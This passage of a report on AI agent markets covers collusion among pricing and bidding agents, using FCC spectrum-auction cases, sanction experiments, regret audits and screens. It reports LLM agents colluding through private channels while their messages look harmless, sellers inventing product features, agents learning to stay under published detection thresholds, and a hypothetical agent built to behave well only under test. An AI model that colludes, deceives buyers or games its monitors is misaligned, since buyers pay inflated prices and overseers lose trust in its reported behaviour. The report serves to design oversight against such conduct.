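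A winning bidder that defaults owes a percentage of its bid or of the licence's later sale price, whichever is lower. If the licence later sells for less than the bid, the bidder also owes the difference. The FCC set the percentage at 20 for Auction 113. A bidder that defaulted on a $10 million bid would owe $4.4 million if the licence resold for $7 million ($3 million plus 20 per cent of $7 million), and $2 million if it resold for $12 million (20 per cent of $10 million).

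The same problem arises in an agent market when one principal runs several agents that appear to compete. The market operator can apply the FCC's test by asking who controls each agent, and treat agents under common control as one bidder.

### Shared officers, advisers and models

Two competing bidders may employ the same person without any agreement between the bidders. How the FCC treats this depends on whether anything can keep the two bidders' information separate.

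| In a spectrum auction | The FCC's treatment | Closest equivalent among agents |
|---|---|---|
| One officer serves two applicants | It presumes that each applicant's bids reach the other | One running agent, or one shared memory, serves two principals |
| One firm advises two applicants through different employees | It allows this if the firm has firewalls, which are not an absolute defence | One vendor runs separate agents with separate memories |
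| One individual knows the bids of two applicants | It sees a greater risk, since nobody can build a firewall inside a person | One model learns from both principals' bids |

FCC staff applied the presumption about officers in Auction 109, a 2021 sale of radio station permits. They found an apparent violation because one individual applicant was also an officer of another applicant, and they did not need to show that any conversation had taken place.

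The analogy works well for a shared memory. If an agent can read notes about both principals' costs and planned prices, the operator should assume that it uses them. But the analogy is too strict for a shared model, because a vendor can start two copies with no common storage, so that neither has access to the other's information. A consultant cannot forget the first client's bids before meeting the second. Access records can show which copy read which file.

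Training a model on customers' bids removes that separation. The bids change the model's numerical weights, and an inspector cannot easily tell from those weights whose bids influenced which price. In a spectrum auction, the vendor could wait until the quiet period ended before training on the bids. A continuous market has no such end date, so the operator has to choose a delay long enough to make old bids useless to a rival.

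The analogy fails altogether when copies of one model behave alike without exchanging information. Two copies may charge the same high price even if they can't communicate, so a rule about communication wouldn't prevent it. A vendor can also raise prices through the default instructions it gives every customer. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, harmless-looking wording was enough to raise prices. The operator could require vendors to file their default instructions, as the FCC requires applicants to disclose their agreements, and could then test those instructions in a simulated market.

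### The Mercury case and what followed

After Mercury used code bids against High Plains, the FCC tried to apply its rule to the bids themselves. In 1997 it proposed a $650,000 penalty for the trailing numbers in those bids, according to its record of the case, *Mercury PCS II, LLC*. That was $50,000 per signal, according to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. Mercury's lawyer replied that many others had done the same, and argued that the FCC's reading would make every public bid collusion, because the amount of a bid is its "substance".

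The FCC withdrew the penalty in 1998 because Mercury had not had fair warning. It also granted Mercury the last nine licences it had been withholding, including the one for Lubbock. Chief Judge Ginsburg (2002), in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission*, explains how unclear the position had been. The FCC had expected open bidding to help bidders police agreements made elsewhere, but had not foreseen that they could collude through the bids themselves. It had described the information in bids as an advantage of the format. When High Plains complained during the auction, FCC staff announced that they had reached no view.

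High Plains appealed against the award of the licence and lost. Ginsburg wrote that the rule "probably did prohibit Mercury's conduct", but that the FCC could reasonably find it ambiguous, and an agency may not punish a firm without adequate notice. Mercury therefore kept all 32 of its licences and paid no fine, although the executive in charge of its bidding had admitted using codes to threaten other bidders. But the FCC's withdrawal order warned future bidders that it would punish such use of the bidding system.

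The Justice Department instead used antitrust law, suing Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding under the Sherman Act on 10 November 1998. According to the department's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), the firms' codes had produced agreements not to compete, which lowered the prices of licences in Lubbock, Indianapolis and Toledo. The department filed proposed settlements with all three firms the same day.

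*United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (Department of Justice, 1998) contains the text of Omnipoint's settlement. It barred Omnipoint for ten years from agreeing with other applicants on prices or on who would take which licence, and from putting anything in a bid that identified a licence. Omnipoint had to appoint a compliance officer and open its records to the department on request. Employees involved in bidding had to sign a statement that they understood the terms and could face criminal contempt charges for breaking them. Omnipoint did not admit wrongdoing or pay any money. Because the case ended without a trial, no court decided whether exchanging code bids amounts to an agreement.

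The FCC has had more success punishing ordinary conversation. It fined Star Wireless and Northeast Communications of Wisconsin $100,000 each for communicating shortly after an auction opened in 2002, and later cut the fines to $75,000. An appeals court upheld Star's fine, as RCR Wireless News' *Court maintains fine on 2002 auction bidder* reports. In 2024 the FCC penalised AT&T for a prohibited communication and for reporting it late. In that order, the FCC said that a communication can break the rule even if it never reaches the people who place the bids. By that reasoning, a company that runs a bidding agent could not excuse itself by showing that only its sales staff had received a rival's plans.

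### Who answers when nobody gave the order

Idowu and colleagues (2026) map the measures people use against collusion onto AI agents. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), these measures cover sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring and auditing, market design and governance. Idowu and colleagues also name four obstacles. It may be unclear who is responsible for an agent's conduct, agents can change identity, harmful collusion can resemble useful cooperation, and agents can adapt to whatever rule they face.

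Responsibility is hardest to assign when two principals have each told an agent to maximise profit and the agents settle on high prices by themselves. US federal courts look for an agreement between the principals. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which recommends rents to competing landlords, concerned software that did pool such data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on that data only if it is at least 12 months old.

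State laws go further but still leave a gap. California's law on common pricing algorithms covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It bars firms from using the software as part of a conspiracy or coercing another firm into adopting the recommended price. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. But the firm is liable only if it took part in an agreement or a concerted practice, and EU law lets it adapt to what it sees its rivals do.

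None of these rules clearly covers two separate agents that learn to keep prices high without sharing data. A market operator can cover this case by contract, making each principal liable for its agent's actions whether or not the principal instructed them. The principal chooses the model, writes the goals and can test the agent before using it, so it is better placed than a buyer to prevent the harm. If the fault lies in the model, the principal can recover its loss from the vendor.

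Strict liability also has a weakness, because the operator must decide which principal to hold liable. In Lee's markets of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, a fine for leading prices upwards would have missed the sellers that gained most. A fine based on gains would have fallen hardest on sellers that tended to charge less. If the operator cannot say what a seller should have done differently, it has repeated the FCC's mistake with Mercury. A safer contract would name the conduct it penalizes, such as retaliating against a rival's price cut in a test.

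### A written ban compared with enforced sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a written ban is enough to prevent collusion. They based their market on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms each make the same two products and decide how much of each to supply. A product's price falls as its total supply rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so the firms can collude by each supplying only that product.

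Firms run by LLM agents played this game under three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule on collusion. The second added a written ban on collusion and market division to the agents' instructions. Under the third, a simple program monitored the public results and applied sanctions. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200, and ended with suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again.

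The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade measured how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
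| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban lowered the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Sanctions lowered the grade for all six combinations of models. They worked through frequent punishment rather than the threat of it alone, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

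These results are good evidence against relying on a written ban, but weaker evidence that fines alone caused the improvement. Agents under sanctions also received a notice every round with what the program was monitoring, their current status and how to recover. The experiment did not test the notices without the fines.

The grade can also miss collusion. In Lin and colleagues' setup, the price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit supplied, and a unit costs a firm either $40 or $50. If the firms compete, the price is about $63 and each earns $1,444 per round. If each firm instead supplies 30 units of each product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,500, but the grade is 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The program also had a signal for firms whose quantities stay too similar, which might have caught this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents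 may learn to game fixed thresholds. Publishing the thresholds gives agents the fair warning that Mercury lacked, but it also shows them how far they can go without being flagged.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain from colluding:

chance of detection × fine ≥ gain from collusion

In the same market, two firms that divide the products each supply 60 units of the one they make cheaply. Each charges $70 and earns $1,800 a round, $356 more than it would earn by competing. The table shows the smallest fine that makes dividing the products unprofitable if the operator checks every round.

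| Chance of detection per round | Smallest fine that deters | Share of the round's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $711 | 40% |
| 25% | $1,422 | 79% |
| 10% | $3,556 | 198% |
| 5% | $7,111 | 395% |

A fine of 35 per cent of profit would be $630 and would deter only if the chance of detection were at least 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent of profit, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough. If the operator checks only once every 30 rounds, the fine has to cover the gain from all 30. With a 25 per cent chance of detection at each check, the fine would have to be about $42,700.

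By this standard, the $650,000 penalty proposed for Mercury was small. High Plains' estimated limit for the Lubbock licence was about $2.4 million above Mercury's winning bid, so if Mercury would otherwise have outbid High Plains, the codes saved it up to that amount. The penalty would not have cancelled a gain of that size even if detection had been certain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, it would have had to be about $9.7 million, over four times the price of the licence.

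Very large fines can harm honest firms when the detector makes mistakes. A firm may specialise because it is good at making one product, and the detector may mistake this for collusion. If the operator wrongly fines an honest firm in one round out of 100, a fine of $7,111 costs that firm $71 a round on average, or 5 per cent of its competitive profit. Better detection lets the operator use smaller fines.

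Leniency for whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection. The FCC requires firms to report breaches but offers no reward, and a firm that reports its own breach can still face a penalty. An agent market could waive the fine for the first participant to hand over messages that show an agreement. The operator would have to watch for entrapment, since an agent might propose a cartel so that it can report the rival that accepts.

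### When an agent does not learn from a penalty

The formula assumes that an agent understands why it lost money. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail, although it studies false advertising rather than collusion. LLM agents wrote product listings in a simulated shop and often invented features to attract buyers. When the agents were told to be honest but were under pressure to compete, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added were still false.

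The shop could not check the claims, so it lowered a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, when buyers complained:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, c sets the overall severity, and the loss is zero if complaints are below 7.5 per cent. This allowance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty without an allowance. The loss is greater for sellers with a high reputation because buyers question them less and catch fewer of their lies.

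The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They improved when the researchers followed each fall in reputation with a short note asking the agent to reconsider what might have caused it. When the agents also remembered the lesson in later rounds, the share of false claims fell by between 17 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Explaining the whole rule in the instructions every round worked less well. Agents then wrote about correcting themselves but still invented about half of the claims they added.

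This suggests that an operator should send an explanation with each fine for collusion, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with their notices. The operator cannot make a principal pass the explanation on to its agent, but a principal that pays the fines has good reason to. The complaint system itself would be of little use against collusion, because a buyer who pays a cartel price for a good coat usually won't find out, as they would if the coat weren't waterproof.

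### Agents that come back under another name

A principal that can replace a banned agent will pay a fine only if this costs less than starting again. Suppose the agent has a $500 deposit with the operator, a reputation worth $100 in future sales, and a replacement cost of $20. The principal can then lose at most $620, however large the fine. In the market above, where collusion gains $356 a round, a $620 loss deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 57 per cent. Suspension is even weaker, since the replacement can start trading in the next round. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study could not leave and return, so the results do not show how well sanctions work when agents can be replaced cheaply.

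The FCC avoids most of this problem by also applying its rule to the bidding company's officers and large owners, and the agency can bar a violator from future auctions. An agent market can do the same if it checks each principal's identity and carries bans and unpaid fines over to any new agent with the same owner.

Deposits help when the operator cannot pursue the principal, for instance because the principal is a shell company or is based abroad. The FCC can keep a violator's upfront payment, down payment or full bid amount. The winners of Auction 113 had to have a total of about $714 million, 20 per cent of their net bids, on deposit by 13 July.

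A deposit has to be as large as the fine it secures, and honest sellers have to pay it too. If checks are rare and the fine is $42,700, a seller that borrows the deposit at 5 per cent interest pays about $2,100 a year. This is minor for a large firm but could keep a small one out of the market, and losing a competitor may encourage collusion more than the deposit deters it. The operator can instead let principals with known assets sign an agreement to be liable for the fine, and require the full deposit only from those it could not otherwise collect from.

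## Testing the rules before opening and checking the records afterwards

The FCC could not rehearse an auction with its real bidders, so it found out about code bids only when companies were already using them. The operator of an agent market can run it hundreds of times with the agents that will take part, and change the rules before anyone loses money. The operator still has to check the records afterwards, because principals replace their agents and an agent may behave differently outside a test.

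### A trial of an imagined procurement market

Suppose a hospital group buys a fixed quantity of gloves every week through a sealed-bid, first-price auction. Four approved suppliers bid through AI agents, and the group pays at most $100 a case. Each supplier's cost changes weekly and is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100 a case.

The tester starts by calculating the benchmarks. The lowest-cost supplier of the four has an average cost of $68. Under competition, each supplier earns the most by bidding its cost plus a quarter of the gap between that cost and $100. The average price is then $76, and the winner earns an average of $8. In a perfect cartel, the lowest-cost supplier bids $100 and earns an average of $32. Suppliers that take turns bidding $100 have an average cost of $80 and earn an average of $20. Their collusion index on profits is 0.5 even though the hospital pays the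 highest possible price, so the tester should record prices as well as profits.

The tester next runs each possible line-up of AI models many times, for 100 weeks per run. If the four suppliers choose among three models, there are 15 line-ups, including those in which all four use the same model. The tester also runs each model against simple programs that bid competitively, which exposes an agent that bids high whatever its rivals do. Finally, it includes some agents instructed to collude, to check that the test can detect them. Tran and Yu did this with pricing agents that they told to hold the monopoly price and punish any price cut. Their test detected the punishment, which was 1.72 times as large as the cut.

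Before the first run, the tester writes down the result that will allow the market to open. Suppose the rule is that in every line-up, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average price must be below $80. A market with a true average of $77 in all 15 line-ups should pass. But if prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $5, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing in every line-up when each is run 20 times. With 80 runs each, the chance is over 99 per cent. A tester who chose 20 runs would probably see a failure, blame bad luck and be tempted to relax the threshold. The larger test needs 480,000 bids, which would cost $4,800 at one cent each.

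The tester then removes rules to see which ones matter. Suppose the market hides suppliers' names, accepts bids only on a fixed form and fines suppliers for retaliation, and the trials give these results:

| Rules in force | Average price |
|---|---|
| All three | $77 |
| All except hidden names | $78 |
| All except fines | $78 |
| All except the fixed form | $84 |
| Only the fixed form | $91 |

Hidden names and fines each make it hard for suppliers to retaliate, the first by concealing whom to target and the second by making retaliation too expensive. Removing only one of these rules therefore has almost no effect, but an operator that dropped both would pay $91. The tester should also remove rules in pairs, and with only three rules it can try all eight combinations.

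The average price does not show why agents bid as they do, so the tester also forces deviations in copies of the market. For example, the tester makes a supplier with a cost of $70 bid $80 in a week when the supplier would have let a rival win at $98. The supplier earns $10. If its rivals then lower their bids and this costs it $12 over the following weeks, the cut was unprofitable. The tester should try small, large and repeated cuts. For agents that can't be copied in the middle of a run, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market or comparing similar markets with and without a forced cut, though the results are less precise.

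The operator repeats the trials with the same threshold whenever a supplier changes its model or instructions, and at fixed intervals for agents that keep learning. The operator's contract with suppliers must require them to report such changes.

Even a careful trial covers only the situations the tester thought of. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. A vendor could similarly build a pricing agent that avoids collusion only during tests.

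### What simulated bidders can reveal about a rule

When the real bidders are companies rather than programs, a designer can train software to stand in for them. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this to compare two versions of a clock auction. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs play the same game repeatedly and each adjusts its strategy to what the others do.

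The auction had two bidders and five licences. One licence had full bandwidth, and each of the other four had 60 per cent as much. At the start of the game, each bidder was asking for three of the smaller licences, so demand was six for a supply of four. The price of a smaller licence had risen to $7.72 million, or about $12.9 million for the equivalent of a full one, while the full licence still cost $12 million. Both bidders might therefore want to switch from two smaller licences to the full one.

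The auctioneer can accept only two of these four drops, since it won't let demand fall below supply. Under the first rule, which Canada has used, it picks a bidder at random and processes that bidder's whole request, so one bidder switches and the other stays where it was. Under the second rule, it picks individual licences at random. Two-thirds of the time, each bidder loses one small licence, which does not free enough eligibility to bid for the full one.

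d'Eon and colleagues drew 25 sets of bidder values and trained two types of learning algorithm on each, ten times under each rule, for 1,000 runs in total. They measured how much each bidder could still gain by changing its strategy while the other's stayed fixed. In 904 runs neither could gain anything, and they discarded 24 runs in which the possible gains were too large.

When the bidders were unsure enough about each other's values, the second rule could produce longer auctions and more revenue, but it also allocated the licences less efficiently. The trained bidders had learned never to switch at the same time, so they kept bidding and prices rose. d'Eon and colleagues then replaced them with simple bidders that always asked for the most profitable licences at current prices. The simple bidders did switch at the same time, licences went unsold, and the first rule appeared to bring in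 more money. A designer who tested only simple bidders would have chosen the wrong rule for raising revenue.

The second rule lost its advantage when the market had a third bidder and one more small licence. In this larger game, the first rule led to longer auctions, more revenue and a more efficient result. However, d'Eon and colleagues could check for remaining gains in only 46 of the 100 runs of their better algorithm, and the other algorithm usually failed to settle on a sound strategy. Real spectrum auctions can have dozens of bidders and hundreds of rounds. Simulated bidders are good at exposing a weakness in a rule, but it would be rash to choose a national auction format based on revenue in a game this small.

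The design of a simulation can also create behaviour that would not occur in a real auction. When the researchers put an artificial limit on the auction's length, weak bidders threatened to keep bidding until the limit, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to stop them. The tester in the glove trial should therefore avoid telling the agents which week is the last. The tester has one advantage over a spectrum regulator, who has to guess how well simulated bidders represent real ones, because it can test the actual agents.

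### Auditing a team for a hidden coalition

Agents that are supposed to work together can also collude, for example if two of a hospital's purchasing agents favour each other at the expense of the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting such collusion in teams of LLM agents. It uses three settings, in which agents schedule patients and move supplies between hospitals, divide software tasks, or arrange meetings. In each setting, a formula defines the team's total reward and each agent's part of it.

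An agent's regret here is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The researchers compare the averages for the two groups:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If the other agents each missed out on 3 points and the coalition's members each missed out on 1, the coalition advantage is 2. A separate language model also read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

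Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which everyone shared one public channel. They tested 19 models, first without any instruction to collude and then with an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

| Result | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
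| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, even without being asked to. The count of 11 is weak support because it includes any rise, however small. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. For the instructed agents, a count of 15 or more would occur by chance only about one time in 100. The researchers also acknowledge that the extra channel gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them without any collusion.

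Agents' messages often didn't match their actions, which is the more useful finding for an operator. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage even though their messages looked harmless. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. An operator with limited resources should therefore watch such agents first. Reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information both reduced collusion.

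To use the method, the operator must know who belongs to the suspected coalition and what the best joint result would be. In a market, the operator often knows neither. Monitoring the agents' stated reasoning can also miss collusion, so the operator needs a test that works on prices and sales.

### Regret audits

Hartline and colleagues propose such a test for sellers that set prices. It measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing every use of one price with a single other price, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. This quantity is called swap regret or calibrated regret.

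Suppose a product costs its seller $2. Half of all days are busy and half are quiet, and the seller can tell them apart. It charges $10 on busy days and $5 on quiet days. The table shows what it would earn from each price, given what its rivals charged.

| Price | Profit on a busy day | Profit on a quiet day | Average if it always charged this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $270 | $120 | $195 |
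| $9 | $490 | $0 | $245 |
| $10 | $400 | $0 | $200 |

The seller earned $260 a day on average, more than any single price would have brought. It therefore has no regret under a weaker measure, which compares the seller only with the best single price. But whenever it charged $10, it could have charged $9 and earned $90 more. Since it charged $10 on half the days, its swap regret is $45 a day.

A seller in a cartel has regret of this kind because it keeps turning down the profit from undercutting its partners. Fear of retaliation doesn't reduce that regret, since it is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed. A competitive seller that learns properly should find the better price, and its regret should shrink towards zero. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues for making shrinking regret a legal requirement, which a regulator could check without seeing any source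 code. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) reports from earlier work that the market outcome is fully competitive if every seller meets this standard.

The auditor needs a record of every price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability its program gave to each possible price. The auditor uses the probabilities to help estimate sales at prices the seller didn't choose. If the program picks $9 on 1 per cent of busy days and sells 70 units on each of them, the auditor multiplies those sales by 100 and counts the other busy days as zero. Over many busy days, this averages out to 70 units a day. The method doesn't work for a price the seller never tries, so the first version of the audit required sellers to try every price occasionally.

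The amount of data can be enormous. For k possible prices up to a maximum of P, a lowest probability m for any price, a permitted regret r and an error rate a, Hartline and colleagues prove that this number of rounds is enough:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k²/a) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

With ten prices, a 1 per cent minimum probability, a permitted regret of 5 per cent of the highest price and a 5 per cent error rate, the formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need over 200 years to complete them. That many rounds is guaranteed to be enough even in the worst case. A later simulation produced informative results from a million rounds, but the audit is still practical only for very busy online markets.

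*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that a seller try every price. If the seller never tries $9, the auditor assumes it would have sold as many units at $9 as at the nearest lower price it tried. This usually overstates the seller's regret, so a seller that wants to pass the audit has a reason to collect better data.

Auctions make the task much easier, since the operator sees every bid and can work out which other bids would have won. Suppose the four glove suppliers take turns winning, with the chosen one bidding $99 and the others $100. Each supplier loses three weeks in four, and in those weeks it could have bid $98 and earned $18 a case on average. Averaged over all weeks, its regret is $13.50 a case, while a supplier that competes earns only $2 on average. A year of weekly auctions would be plenty to reveal regret this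 large.

#### What a pass means

The auditor rarely knows a seller's exact cost. It assumes a range and uses whichever cost in that range makes the seller look best, so a seller can pass because its high prices would make sense for a less efficient firm. Hartline and colleagues showed this with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.10 and 0.20. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret at its true cost was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. Its estimated regret at an assumed cost of 0.30 was only 0.003. The seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost fairly well, but pass if the auditor's range of plausible costs included 0.30. An operator can narrow the range by requiring pricing software to record the cost its user enters.

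Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, because a badly designed agent that overprices and loses customers also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in failing such an agent, since sellers can easily find software that optimises better. Passing the audit is therefore a reasonable condition for entering a market, but failing it would be a poor basis for a fine.

The operator has to audit all the sellers, because one seller can lead another to high prices even if the second has low regret, and then only the first will fail the audit. A pass covers only the period in the records, so a new model needs a new audit.

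Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the simpler policy of forbidding pricing agents from exchanging any information, even through their prices, would also outlaw ordinary learning. They prove that for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which an agent that learns well from its results can't avoid picking up useful information about its rivals. The proof uses games built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that this happens in every market, but it does count against a blanket ban. They recommend statistical tests on live data and closer scrutiny of shared vendors.

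### Screens and false alarms

A screen takes less work than a regret audit because it only looks for suspicious patterns. Electricity regulators watch for prices that bunch together and for producers that hold back capacity at the same time, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). In public procurement, some authorities use machine learning to search for patterns in the spread of bids and the order in which bidders win.

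Three common screens would work as follows in the glove market:

- **Price variance.** If suppliers compete, their changing costs make the winning price vary with a standard deviation of about $4.90. A cartel that always charges $99 has none. Stable costs would also reduce the variation.
- **Bid rotation.** Four different winners in four weeks happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. If the suppliers then win in the same order for another eight weeks, the chance of the whole pattern is about one in 700,000. But a supplier that has just used up its stock may bid high for innocent reasons.
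- **Market shares.** Among equally strong suppliers, each should win about 13 of 52 auctions, give or take three. All four would win exactly 13 in fewer than three years out of 1,000. Long contracts or fixed capacity can keep shares steady without collusion.

In an auction of many different lots, the operator could add Bajari and Yeo's test of whether a bidder's choices fit stable values.

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 pairs of competing sellers and 1 per cent of them collude. If the screen flags 80 per cent of colluding pairs and 5 per cent of honest ones, it will flag 80 colluding pairs and 495 honest ones.

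| | Colluding pairs | Honest pairs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged once | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flagged again by an independent test | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

If the operator fined every flagged pair, 86 per cent of the fines would fall on honest sellers. A second test of the same accuracy raises the share of correct flags to 72 per cent but misses another 16 colluding pairs. The improvement is this large only if the two tests have independent errors. Stable costs could cause both a variance screen and a market-share screen to flag honest sellers, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as a forced deviation in a copy of the market. Cramton and Schwartz also needed a second check in their search, which narrowed 559 candidate bids to 37 bouts of signalling.

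At $200 per pair, checking all 575 flagged pairs would cost $115,000, or about $1,800 for each of the 64 colluding pairs that the second test confirms. If the screen's false-alarm rate were cut from 5 to 0.5 per cent, only about 130 pairs would need checking, and 62 per cent of them would be colluding.

### Signs that a rule has stopped working

The operator should compare live records with the results of its trials. These changes deserve investigation even if every seller still passes the individual tests:

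| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise while costs and demand stay the same | The agents have changed or learned to coordinate | Repeat the trials with the current models |
| Sellers start to favour odd quantities or delivery dates | Bids carry messages | Remove or round the field and watch prices |
| Rivals respond to one seller's cuts but ignore the same cuts from others | They can identify that seller | Change all pseudonyms at once |
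| Sellers pay fines repeatedly without changing their behaviour | The fine is too small, or the agents never learn why they paid it | Compare the fine with the gain and send explanations |
| New accounts appear soon after bans | Banned principals are returning | Check who owns the accounts |
| Flags suddenly stop but prices stay high | Agents have learned the screen's thresholds | Try a screen that sellers haven't seen |

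To investigate any of these, the operator needs to know which agent made each bid. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can change a model slightly and present it as a new one, so a name like "Model A" is almost useless as a record. The log should contain the exact model version, the principal's identity, the instructions, every bid and cancelled offer, and any messages. For a regret audit, the log should also include the agent's costs and the probability of each price the agent might have charged.

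The market operator collects most of this information, but earning a commission gives it a financial reason to overlook collusion. At 2 per cent, it receives $1.52 a case when gloves cost $76 and $2 when they cost $100. An independent auditor should therefore receive a copy of the records as trading happens, so that the operator can't edit them after a complaint. The buyers should help choose the auditor, since they pay the high prices.

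Sellers should see only their own records, because with the full log they could see who made each past offer, which hidden names are meant to prevent. Outside researchers should also have access, since economists learned much of what is known about signalling in spectrum auctions by studying the FCC's published bids. In a continuous market, the operator can let them study older records under a confidentiality agreement.
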